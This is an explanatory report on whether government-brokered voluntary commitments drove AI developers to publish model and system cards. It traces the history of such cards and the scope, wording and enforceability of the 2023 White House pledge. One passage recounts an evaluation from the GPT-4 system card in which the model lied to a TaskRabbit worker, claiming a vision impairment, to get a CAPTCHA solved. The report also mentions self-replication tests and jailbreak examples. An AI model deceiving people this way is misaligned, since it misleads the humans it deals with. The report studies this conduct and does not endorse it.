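# Government-Brokered Commitments to Publish AI Model Reports and the Spread of System Cards

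## What system cards are and how they might spread

A system card is a public document in which an AI developer describes what a system can do, where it fails, how it was tested and which risks remain once safeguards are in place. OpenAI published one with its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Four months later, the United States government secured promises from leading developers to publish similar reports, and other governments then made requests of their own. By 2025, several of the largest developers were publishing such documents under various names. It is unclear how much the promises contributed, since the companies also had rivals to match, customers to reassure and possible laws to prepare for.

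### Cards, frameworks and promises

"Model report" is the broadest term and covers any public document about one AI model's abilities, limits and tests, whatever its publisher calls it. The model card is the short, standard kind. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a one- or two-page record to accompany any trained machine-learning model (a program that has learned its behaviour from data). It has sections on the model's intended uses, performance, test data and caveats. They wanted separate results for different groups of people, such as by age, sex or skin type, because face-analysis software had been found to make far more errors on darker-skinned women. One of their two worked examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

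A system card is longer than a model card and covers the model as people use it, including its usage policies, access controls and monitoring. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis and wheels to go anywhere, and credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk arises in the whole system.

A document's label is a poor guide to its contents. Developers often use "model card" for reports on whole systems, according to the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Google favours that name, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and Meta has a library of 22 "system cards" that mostly explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues. Counting documents by title would therefore miss some relevant reports and include others that have little to do with the safety of a new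 model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* is an example of the longer format. It covers twelve risk areas, including convincing false statements, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons proliferation and economic effects. OpenAI had more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, probe the model for flaws, a practice called red teaming. The card compares an early version of GPT-4, which had minimal safety measures, with the launch version. The early version would help a user find sellers of illegal goods or plan an attack, but the launch version was much safer in most cases. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version also scored 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points above it at avoiding invented details when working from a supplied text. A preliminary test by an outside group, the Alignment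 Research Center, found that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own.

OpenAI was fairly frank about the limits of this work. It called its safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases", admitted that it had cherry-picked its examples, and noted that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also left custom fine-tuning and image abilities out of the card's scope. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with the card, gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training computation or dataset, and OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. The company that publishes a system card chooses the tests and decides what to leave out.

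A safety framework, by contrast, is a company-wide policy on how the developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. It need not discuss any particular model. AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the usual contents: thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, measures to keep risk below them, and a procedure for when those measures fail, which in the extreme case means not deploying the model or not developing it. A framework can also include a promise to report on models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the developer promises to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports whenever it deploys a model. Still, a company can publish a framework without publishing anything about its newest model.

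A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company negotiates with a government and that no law directly enforces. A company that publicly agrees to one is a signatory. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list the ways such a promise can have little effect. A company may decline to take part, claim to take part but do nothing, keep only part of its promise, or act in ways outsiders cannot check.

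Governments have brokered three commitments that bear on model reports:

- On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out and which include a promise to publish reports on significant new models.
- On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised above all to publish safety frameworks.
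- In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large advanced economies launched the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, has collected companies' reports on how they apply it.

The White House commitment calls for a report on each significant new model, and Wang and colleagues note that transparency reporting is one of the Hiroshima code's 11 actions. The Seoul text mentions public reporting only in a list of practices that the signatories affirm. But OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* shows that companies reporting to the OECD on the Hiroshima code describe their risk management at the level of the organisation, so even a thorough filing is not a system card.

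### Five explanations

At least five things could explain why a developer that has signed one of these commitments releases a system card with a new model.

The most obvious possible explanation is a commitment effect, in which the company published because it had promised a government that it would. Breaking the promise carries no fine, but it can embarrass the company, and staff who want more disclosure can cite the promise in internal arguments. The strength of this pressure depends on whether anyone checks that the company complied. Within days of the White House announcement, Morar and Trivedi (2023) complained in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that the pledges were vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines.

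System cards can also spread through peer emulation, without government involvement. Once one developer publishes a card, reporters and researchers begin to expect the same of others, and a rival without one looks careless. But competition can also discourage disclosure. OpenAI, for example, cited competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's technical details. The parts of a report that flatter a company or require little sacrifice should therefore spread faster through emulation than the parts that help its competitors.

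In codification, by contrast, leading companies already publish reports, and the government then writes down their practice and asks them to sign it. There are signs of this. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card four months before the White House announced its list of commitments, and the Seoul commitments place public reporting among "current best practices", which suggests that governments were not introducing a new practice.

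A developer may instead publish system cards because it expects a law to require them. The White House described its commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A developer expecting such a law might start early to spread the cost, or to show legislators that no law is needed. The card would be the same on release under either motive, but the developer's lobbying would be very different.

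The last explanation is demand from customers or critics. Mitchell and colleagues expected that developers would have a reason to supply model cards because potential users could then compare models and choose better. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyses some 32,000 model cards, offers some support for this. It includes an intervention study in which the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. But buyers mostly want to know what a product does. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies they examined reported their models' capabilities, and attributed this to market forces. Pressure to describe dangerous behaviour is more likely to come from critics, who do not pay for the product.

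For each explanation, the table gives the pattern expected if that explanation alone were correct. "Political backing fades" covers cases such as a change of government. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments Biden's administration had secured formally stayed in place.

| Explanation | When reports appear | Who publishes | What the reports contain | When political backing fades |
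|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment effect | After signing, with little before | Signatories, far more than other developers | Items that follow the pledge's wording | Reports become later, thinner or rarer |
| Peer emulation | Soon after a rival's report, whatever the date of signing | Close competitors of the first publisher, signatories or not | The rival's headings, tests and outside evaluators | No change while leading rivals keep publishing |
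| Codification | Before signing, with no jump afterwards | Companies that already reported, which are also the likeliest to sign | The same items as before; the pledge's wording follows the reports | No change |
| Anticipation of law | As bills advance or legal deadlines approach | Companies that the law would cover, signatories or not | Items from draft laws, including some absent from the pledge | Reports continue if a law still looks likely, and shrink if it does not |
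| Demand from customers or critics | At product launches, or after public criticism | Companies with buyers to win or critics to answer | What buyers compare and critics ask about | No change |

Several cells look alike, and the content column is the easiest to misread. A close match between a pledge and the reports that follow it could mean that companies followed the pledge, or that officials based it on existing reports. The match is evidence of a commitment effect only for items that nobody reported before the pledge and that signatories began to report after it. Peer emulation and customer demand differ mainly in what prompts a report, so separating them requires exact release dates.

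More than one of these explanations can be true. A pledge might have no effect on a company that already published cards but a considerable effect on one that had never written any. It might also make cards more detailed without changing how many are published.

### The selection effect

Even if every signatory publishes good reports and most other developers do not, the pledge may have caused none of the difference, because companies choose whether to sign. In this setting, a selection effect is the error of crediting a commitment with behaviour that its signatories would have shown anyway.

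In a hypothetical group of ten developers, five are established reporters that score 80 out of 100 for their public reporting, and the other five score 40. A government offers all ten a reporting pledge. Signing takes the established reporters almost no extra effort, so four of them sign, along with one of the weaker companies. The signatories average (4 × 80 + 40) / 5 = 72, and the five developers that don't sign average (80 + 4 × 40) / 5 = 48. The signatories' average is 24 points higher, even though no company has changed what it publishes.

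Comparing signatories' scores before and after the pledge does not solve the problem. Suppose every developer gains 10 points over the next year by copying the industry's best reports. The signatories' rise from 72 to 82 would look like an effect of the pledge, even though the other developers also rose, from 48 to 58. Subtracting the others' gain from the signatories' gives a better estimate of the pledge's effect, 10 − 10 = 0, which is correct in this example.

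That method also has a weakness, which matters for AI developers because they watch each other so closely. If the pledge caused the signatories' 10-point gain and the remaining companies then copied them, the scores would still be 82 and 58. The subtraction would again give zero, even though no company's score would have risen without the pledge. Only the order of events could distinguish the two cases.

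Wang and colleagues rated the companies that signed the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using public information up to the end of 2024. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the July signers' extra time explains little of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices fit the commitments better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other signatories. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

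These two findings are nearly the same, because the July signers are the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early did not raise the others' scores.

The selection explanation is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the pledge and did not score them as they were before it, so their figures contain neither of the comparisons in the ten-company example. The scores also cover all eight commitments, including security and watermarking, not just public reporting.

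### Pledges, laws or example

The five explanations have different implications for what governments should do next. If commitments change behaviour, further pledges are a quick and easy tool, and it makes sense to bring in more companies and check that they keep their pledges. The OECD's current effort leans this way. In May 2026 it launched a streamlined version of its reporting framework, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized enterprises (OECD, 2026).

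If pledges mostly codify what companies already do, they change the least at the companies most willing to sign, and governments would need another way to reach developers that report badly or not at all. California's legislators took roughly this view in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces in part. They found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that reporting was uneven, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary.

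If companies publish reports because they expect legislation, pledges and laws are not really alternatives, and a government that offered pledges as a replacement for legislation would remove the reason the pledges worked. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, left open whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation.

If system cards spread because firms copy industry leaders, governments could reasonably rely on those leaders' example, though other firms might also copy a leader that stops publishing. If customer demand drives the spread instead, governments might do more by refusing to buy systems without adequate documentation than by brokering commitments.

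Legislatures can do harm by trusting public commitments too much or too little. Wang and colleagues warn that a commitment can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing, and a legislature misled by this may put off a law it needs. A legislature that dismisses pledges too quickly could lose a tool that works on exactly the companies without a habit of reporting. Wang and colleagues propose that each company publish, six months after signing, what it did for each commitment, so that outsiders can see whether the promise changed its behavior.

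## System cards before the pledges, 2018 to July 2023

When seven companies signed the White House commitments on 21 July 2023, the practice of publishing reports on AI models was almost five years old. It had started in the companies' own research groups, and several of the signatories had adopted some version of it. Judging whether the commitments changed what companies publish therefore requires knowing what these seven were publishing before.

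### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues released their model card proposal in October 2018, and eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They took the idea from older industries. Electronics manufacturers issue datasheets that show how a component performs under different test conditions, and the US Food and Drug Administration had required since 1998 that clinical trials break down results by groups such as age, race and gender. Nothing comparable existed for machine-learning models, and people often discovered a model's flaws only once it was in use.

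A full model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The section on intended use includes a warning about unsuitable uses, an idea taken from labels on food and toys. Mitchell and colleagues also made the format easy for companies to accept. They conceded that developers might not be able to describe their training data in full, and wrote that the section on model details should not oblige anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. A company could therefore follow the format without disclosing its most valuable information.

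By early 2022 Meta described model cards as a broadly accepted standard. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a proposal from the same month as the White House announcement, notes that larger corporations in particular were using them. The proposal also suggests that regulation already seemed close, since it ties items such as a description of the model's capabilities and limitations to provisions of the European Union's draft AI law.

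A model card describes one model, but many models and some ordinary software together decide the order of posts in an Instagram feed. The same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. In February 2022, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, proposed a "system card" that covers the whole system. The card opens with a short description and a diagram of the components. Readers can then open the model card for each model, follow a sample input through the system step by step, and change the input to see how the result changes.

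Meta released the first system card that week, a prototype for Instagram's feed ranking that it hoped both experts and ordinary users would understand. *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) describes the prototype. Meta warned that cards could go out of date as systems changed, and that too much detail might help someone attack or reverse-engineer them. Procope and colleagues left fairness, robustness and accountability for future work, so the original format had no section for safety tests. By 29 June 2023 Meta had published 22 cards in 22 languages. They explained why a video appeared in a feed but did not cover Meta's language models.

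OpenAI adopted the idea of documenting the whole system, but for a different purpose. In April 2022 it began previewing DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, to a small group of trusted users. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), those users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May, and the company was about to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. OpenAI released a document with the preview titled "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations", which it counts as a system card.

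The DALL·E 2 document added outside testing to the system card format, and OpenAI cites it in the GPT-4 card as a precedent for having specialists attack a system in their own fields. It also added discussion of effects beyond the product, including the possibility that a successful demonstration would prompt others to invest more in similar technology. A press article reprinted by the AI Incident Database called the approach a positive step compared with GPT-3, an earlier language model that OpenAI had given to selected companies despite knowing about its bias problems. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the journalist that the company had so far probed GPT-3 for bias and released it commercially in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models".

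### Inside the GPT-4 System Card

The GPT-4 System Card is about 30 pages long before its references and appendix, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had one or two pages in mind. A footnote cites their paper, Meta's system cards and the DALL·E 2 document as inspiration. The card has an introduction, a long section on the risks OpenAI observed, and shorter sections on changes to the model, the safeguards around it, and remaining problems and next steps. The appendix contains full versions of prompts and answers abridged in the body.

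The outside experts, whom OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, probed successive versions of the model by hand. OpenAI also built automatic tests that prompted the model for hate speech and for self-harm or illicit advice, and measured how often the answers broke OpenAI's content policy.

Each of the twelve risk areas has its own subsection, with evidence of widely varying quality. On weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. On cybersecurity, contracted specialists found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits for them. The evidence on bias is mostly anecdotal. Some versions of the model, for example, tended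 to hedge when users asked whether women should be allowed to vote. The body of the card has no table of results by age, sex or ethnicity, the feature Mitchell and colleagues had pressed for hardest.

In the best-known test in the GPT-4 system card, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assessed whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. ARC tried the model on tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one case the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

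ARC found that GPT-4 was not yet up to the overall task, but it tested only early versions, which it could not fine-tune. The final model, which ARC never had, could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could reliably judge the danger, but released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests.

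Two other subsections have no real counterpart in a model card. One covers what happens when the model has tools. A tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a chemical synthesis planner and a program that checks whether a chemical is for sale. With these tools, GPT-4 found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned in the card that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The other subsection covers what OpenAI called acceleration, the risk that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between developers and lower their safety standards. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the details of the launch would affect this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce it. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and launched GPT-4 without the further delay.

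The section on changes to the model has more numbers. OpenAI filtered some erotic text out of the training data and trained the model on people's ratings of its answers. It also had GPT-4 grade answers against written rubrics, and used the grades to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reported that in its own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a public set of test prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Outsiders could not reproduce the figures from OpenAI's internal test sets.

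The next section, which makes the document a system card, covers usage policies, the reviewers and automated classifiers that look for abuse, and the penalties for users who keep breaking the rules, which range from a warning to a ban. The card also contains examples of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, including one that OpenAI described as among the most effective known at the time. OpenAI would probably have left these examples out if the card were purely advertising.

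The GPT-4 system card has changed since its release. OpenAI posted six versions of the accompanying technical report between March 2023 and March 2024. The copy of the card OpenAI now hosts describes a flaw involving DALL·E 3, an image generator released after GPT-4. The current text is therefore good but imperfect evidence of what OpenAI disclosed before the pledges.

### OpenAI's comment to the NTIA

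On 13 April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI replied on 12 June, just over five weeks before the White House announcement. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) lists system cards first among the company's existing practices. OpenAI called them a key part of its approach for new systems it deploys, and counted two so far, for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4. It said outsiders could reasonably expect information about use policies, access controls and monitoring.

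The same passage gives two more reasons for writing the cards. Preparing them helps to shape OpenAI's internal practices, and publishing them "illustrates those practices for others" who want to develop AI responsibly. So OpenAI hoped that others would learn from its cards, which fits the idea that system cards spread by example, though it doesn't show that anyone did learn from them.

Elsewhere in the comment, OpenAI saw a role for itself and other companies in making voluntary commitments on issues such as "pre-deployment testing, content provenance, and trust and safety", even before new laws took full effect. Public reporting is not on that list, and OpenAI had presented it as something it already did. This is some of the clearest evidence that the pledges codified existing practice, at least for this one company. OpenAI also supported registration and licensing for future generations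 of the most capable models, under which licence holders might have to carry out risk assessments before release. These positions are roughly what one would expect from a company that anticipated legislation and hoped to influence it.

OpenAI's count of two system cards included none for ChatGPT, the product that made the company famous. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between DALL·E 2 and GPT-4. Publishing a card with each new system was therefore an aspiration, or at most a very recent habit.

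### What the seven companies had published

Of the other six signatories, Anthropic came closest to OpenAI's practice. When it released Claude 2, ten days before the White House announcement, it published "Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models", which included tests for harmful answers, bias and truthfulness. Google and Meta put their safety results in research papers. The technical report for Google's PaLM 2 had a model card and tests for toxic and biased output, but it covered the models, not the products that used them, such as the chatbot Bard. Meta's paper on Llama 2 also had a model card, and it reported human ratings of the chat model's safety and described its red teaming.

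Microsoft is hard to classify because its main AI product, the chat feature in its Bing search engine, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its paper on responsible AI in the new Bing described red teaming and safeguards in the deployed product but gave few results. Amazon had been publishing "AI Service Cards" for products such as face matching since late 2022, but Titan, the language model family it announced in April 2023, seems to have had no public report at that stage. Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, published a technical memo on its Inflection-1 model that concentrated on capability benchmarks.

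| Company | Last flagship model before 21 July 2023 | Document published with it | Date | Safety tests reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Titan (limited preview) | Apparently none; service cards covered other products | April 2023 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Model card with evaluations | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Technical report with a model card | May 2023 | Yes, for the models and not the products |
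| Inflection | Inflection-1 | Technical memo | June 2023 | Apparently not; capability benchmarks only |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Research paper with a model card | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Bing chat, running on GPT-4 | Paper on responsible AI in Bing | February 2023 | Described, with few results |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | System card and technical report | March 2023 | Yes |

A company could get a "yes" in the last column with just a handful of bias tests. The two negative entries are the least certain, because it is harder to show that a document never existed than that one did.

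Four of the seven companies had published safety results for their latest flagship model before the announcement. Only OpenAI's document was a full system card, covering safeguards and monitoring as well as test results. The other three were reports on models, though Anthropic's went well beyond the short format of 2018.

The reports on PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 came out before the White House announced the pledges on 21 July 2023, but they may have been partly a response to government requests. All three followed the NTIA's request for comments in April, and Llama 2's appeared three days before the announcement. The White House must have been negotiating with the companies for some time by then. The timing probably matters little for Google and Meta, because Google's 2022 paper on the first PaLM and Meta's February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA already contained model cards and tests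 for bias and toxic output.

Anthropic launched the first Claude in March 2023, apparently without a document comparable to a system card, and published one only in July. The timing doesn't show whether it was following OpenAI's example from four months earlier, preparing for a pledge it knew was coming, or simply needed the time.

Much of the practice predated the pledges. Model cards were routine at the big research companies, and OpenAI had twice published the longer kind of report without a government request. Neither Amazon nor Inflection seems to have reported safety tests on its language models, and even OpenAI had not published a card for every major release. Any effect of the commitments should be easiest to see in the first reports from Amazon and Inflection, and in whether the other companies began to publish with every significant model.

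## What the White House commitment of July 2023 asked for

The talks behind the White House commitments go back at least to 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the heads of four AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google (White House, 2023). According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023), they discussed the need for more transparency about AI systems, ways of checking that the systems are safe, and protection against attackers. The commitments, made eleven weeks later, covered all three subjects.

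AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the July announcement's fact sheet, which mentions a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity that the companies had requested. The White House also consulted 20 other governments. Little else about the negotiations seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell who drafted the promise on reporting or what the companies refused to sign. The law firm Kelley Drye observed in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the companies had agreed only to what they wanted, and that the list left out the data used to train models.

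On 21 July President Biden appeared with executives from the seven companies and called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to VOA's *AI Firms Strike Deal With White House on Safety Guidelines* (2023). Of the seven people named in Yao's *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (2023), only Amodei was one of the four chief executives from the May meeting. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google sent other senior executives.

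Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Apple had already announced its AI features, Apple Intelligence.

### The promise to publish reports

The sixth of the eight commitments is the one on public reporting. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

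- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it would be responsible to make the results public;
- any major weaknesses that affect what the model is suitable for;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

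The first commitment, on red teaming, adds a fifth item, the companies' red-teaming and safety procedures, which they promise to disclose in the same reports. A reader should therefore learn how a company tested its model as well as what it found. The commitment also lists areas that deserve significant attention in red teaming: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; tool use and control of physical systems; models' ability to copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias.

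The exception for dangerous capabilities exists because a detailed account of how a model helped testers make a pathogen could help someone else do it. But each company decides what is responsible to disclose, and it need not tell anyone that it has held something back. The text attaches the exception only to the safety evaluations, not to the results of adversarial testing, although red teaming for biological weapons would produce the same sensitive findings. A company that withheld those results would presumably rely on the exception anyway. The wording is firmer about publishing a report, which companies "commit" to do, than about what the report "should" include.

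OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had already covered most of these subjects. The sixth commitment's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" resemble the section on intended use in the 2018 model card. The companies did not promise to disclose the technical details that OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. The similarity to the GPT-4 card suggests that the commitment largely codified OpenAI's existing practice, but the list would have been new work for Amazon and Inflection.

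### Which models needed a report

The promise covers only certain models, and the White House changed the scope between the first two rounds. The July version, which OpenAI posted on its website, covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL·E 2 as models a new one would have to surpass. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful than the signatory's own "current most advanced model".

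The companies undertook the July commitments "immediately", according to the fact sheet, but the commitments did not require a report for any model then on the market. In a commentary by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist pointed out that the promises did not apply to new systems only as capable as GPT-4, or to narrower systems.

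Neither version explains how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. A hypothetical example with invented scores shows how much the wording matters. On signing day, the best model in the industry scores 100 and belongs to Company A, while Company B's best model scores 70. Three releases follow, in this order:

1. Company A releases a new flagship that scores 130 and leads the industry.
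2. Company B releases a strong model that scores 110, well behind A's flagship.
3. Company A releases a cheaper model that scores 115, replacing an older cheap model that scored 60.

Whether these releases need reports also depends on whether "current" refers to the date of each release or the date of signing. The threshold rises as models improve under the first reading and stays fixed under the second.

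| Release | July wording, bar set on release day | July wording, bar set on signing day | September wording, bar set on release day | September wording, bar set on signing day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leader (A, 130) | Report (130 > 100) | Report (130 > 100) | Report (130 > 100) | Report (130 > 100) |
| Strong model behind the leader (B, 110) | No report (110 < 130) | Report (110 > 100) | Report (110 > 70) | Report (110 > 70) |
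| Cheaper successor (A, 115) | No report (115 < 130) | Report (115 > 100) | No report (115 < 130) | Report (115 > 100) |

If the bar rises as better models come out, the July wording requires a report only from the company that takes the lead. The September wording also requires one from the company catching up. Neither covers the cheaper successor, even though it is better than anything on sale when the companies signed and may reach far more people than the flagship. If the bar was fixed on signing day, all three releases need a report under both versions.

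The rising bar is probably closer to what the companies thought they were signing. "Frontier" normally means whatever is most advanced at the time, and a bar fixed in 2023 would eventually cover almost every new language model, however ordinary. The fixed bar has some support, because the July clause lists particular models from that summer and Fist compared new systems with "today's best". In any case, a company with a model just below the bar had a reasonable argument for publishing nothing.

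On that reading, the July pledge required least from the companies with the thinnest records of safety reporting. Amazon and Inflection would have owed a report only after their models overtook everyone else's, which neither company was close to achieving. Their not having published a first safety report would therefore not have been a clear breach.

The White House doesn't seem to have explained the change, but it was probably because of the new signatories. Most of the eight were far from the industry frontier, so the July clause would have left them with nothing to report. Even the September clause had little to apply to for some of them. Wang and colleagues note that the White House gave the same commitments to companies that largely do not develop models.

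The September text was looser in other respects. The White House added that a company's responsibilities depend on its role in developing AI, and that red teams should attend to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The White House did not change the sixth commitment.

The September wording probably does not bind the first seven companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes a "second round" from eight named companies and doesn't mention the first seven accepting a new text. The White House could not widen OpenAI's promise by writing a different one for IBM. Wang and colleagues do describe the White House as having modified the scope of "the commitments", as if there were a single text, and a company might find it awkward to insist on the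 narrower version. But showing that one of the original seven broke its word by not reporting on a model behind the leader would require evidence that the company had adopted the September wording. It is less clear which version Apple accepted, though the later one seems more likely.

### No deadline, format or monitor

The companies promised reports "for" their new releases but set no deadline, so a company that published a report three months after launch could claim to have kept its word. Adversarial testing that helps a company decide whether a model is fit for deployment has to happen before deployment, but the company can write it up whenever it likes.

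The pledge also requires no particular format, unlike the 2018 model card, which had nine named sections. It lists topics but sets no minimum level of detail, so one paragraph on bias would count as a discussion of bias.

The White House also did not define a public release. Companies often open a model to a few customers first, then to paying users, then to everyone, and they also update models without changing the name. The July clause lists Titan among "currently released models" when Amazon had opened it only as a limited preview. This is slight evidence that a preview could count as a release, but the sixth commitment adds the words "significant" and "public" without explaining them.

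Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. *White House and Big Tech Companies Release Commitments Managing AI*, an NPR story carried by WFDD, noted that there was no exact outline for how the White House could hold the companies to account. Fist wanted some way for companies to prove that they had done what they promised, especially on security, where there is "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well enough.

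Outsiders could at least try to check the sixth commitment because the companies had promised to publish the reports, but the vague wording made this difficult. When two members of Wang and colleagues' team separately scored the signatories, they disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to how unevenly the companies documented their work.

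Finally, there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear how much force they would have without legislation. Several lawyers, however, thought existing laws might be enough to give them force.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It has long used Section 5 against companies that break published promises. The law firm Kelley Drye made the fullest case for applying Section 5 to the AI pledges. Senior executives affirmed the commitments in public at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes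 for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also judges a statement by the "net impression" it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful wording can't always protect a company.

Other sources support parts of this argument. Another law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no enforcement terms in the commitments but agreed that breaking them could expose a company to liability under Section 5. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) explains that the FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive or actually deceived anyone. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

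The argument is weaker for the sixth commitment. The International Center for Law & Economics summarises the usual requirement as a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It was criticising a different FTC proposal, from 2026, but the same requirement would apply here.

There is clearly a promise, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken it, because the company can reply that its model was out of scope, that the report is still coming, or that it held back details responsibly. The FTC's best answer would be the net impression the promise gives an ordinary reader. The White House fact sheet describes companies "publicly reporting their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" and does not mention the industry frontier, so an ordinary reader would expect reports on nearly every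 product. But the White House wrote that summary, and the version on OpenAI's website includes the scope clause.

Materiality is also a problem, because the FTC would have to argue that the promise of a report mattered to people choosing a chatbot, and most of them have probably never heard of a system card. The privacy cases were easier because it was clear whether a company belonged to Safe Harbor, and customers care what happens to their data. Kelley Drye also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so they are weaker evidence of what a court would accept.

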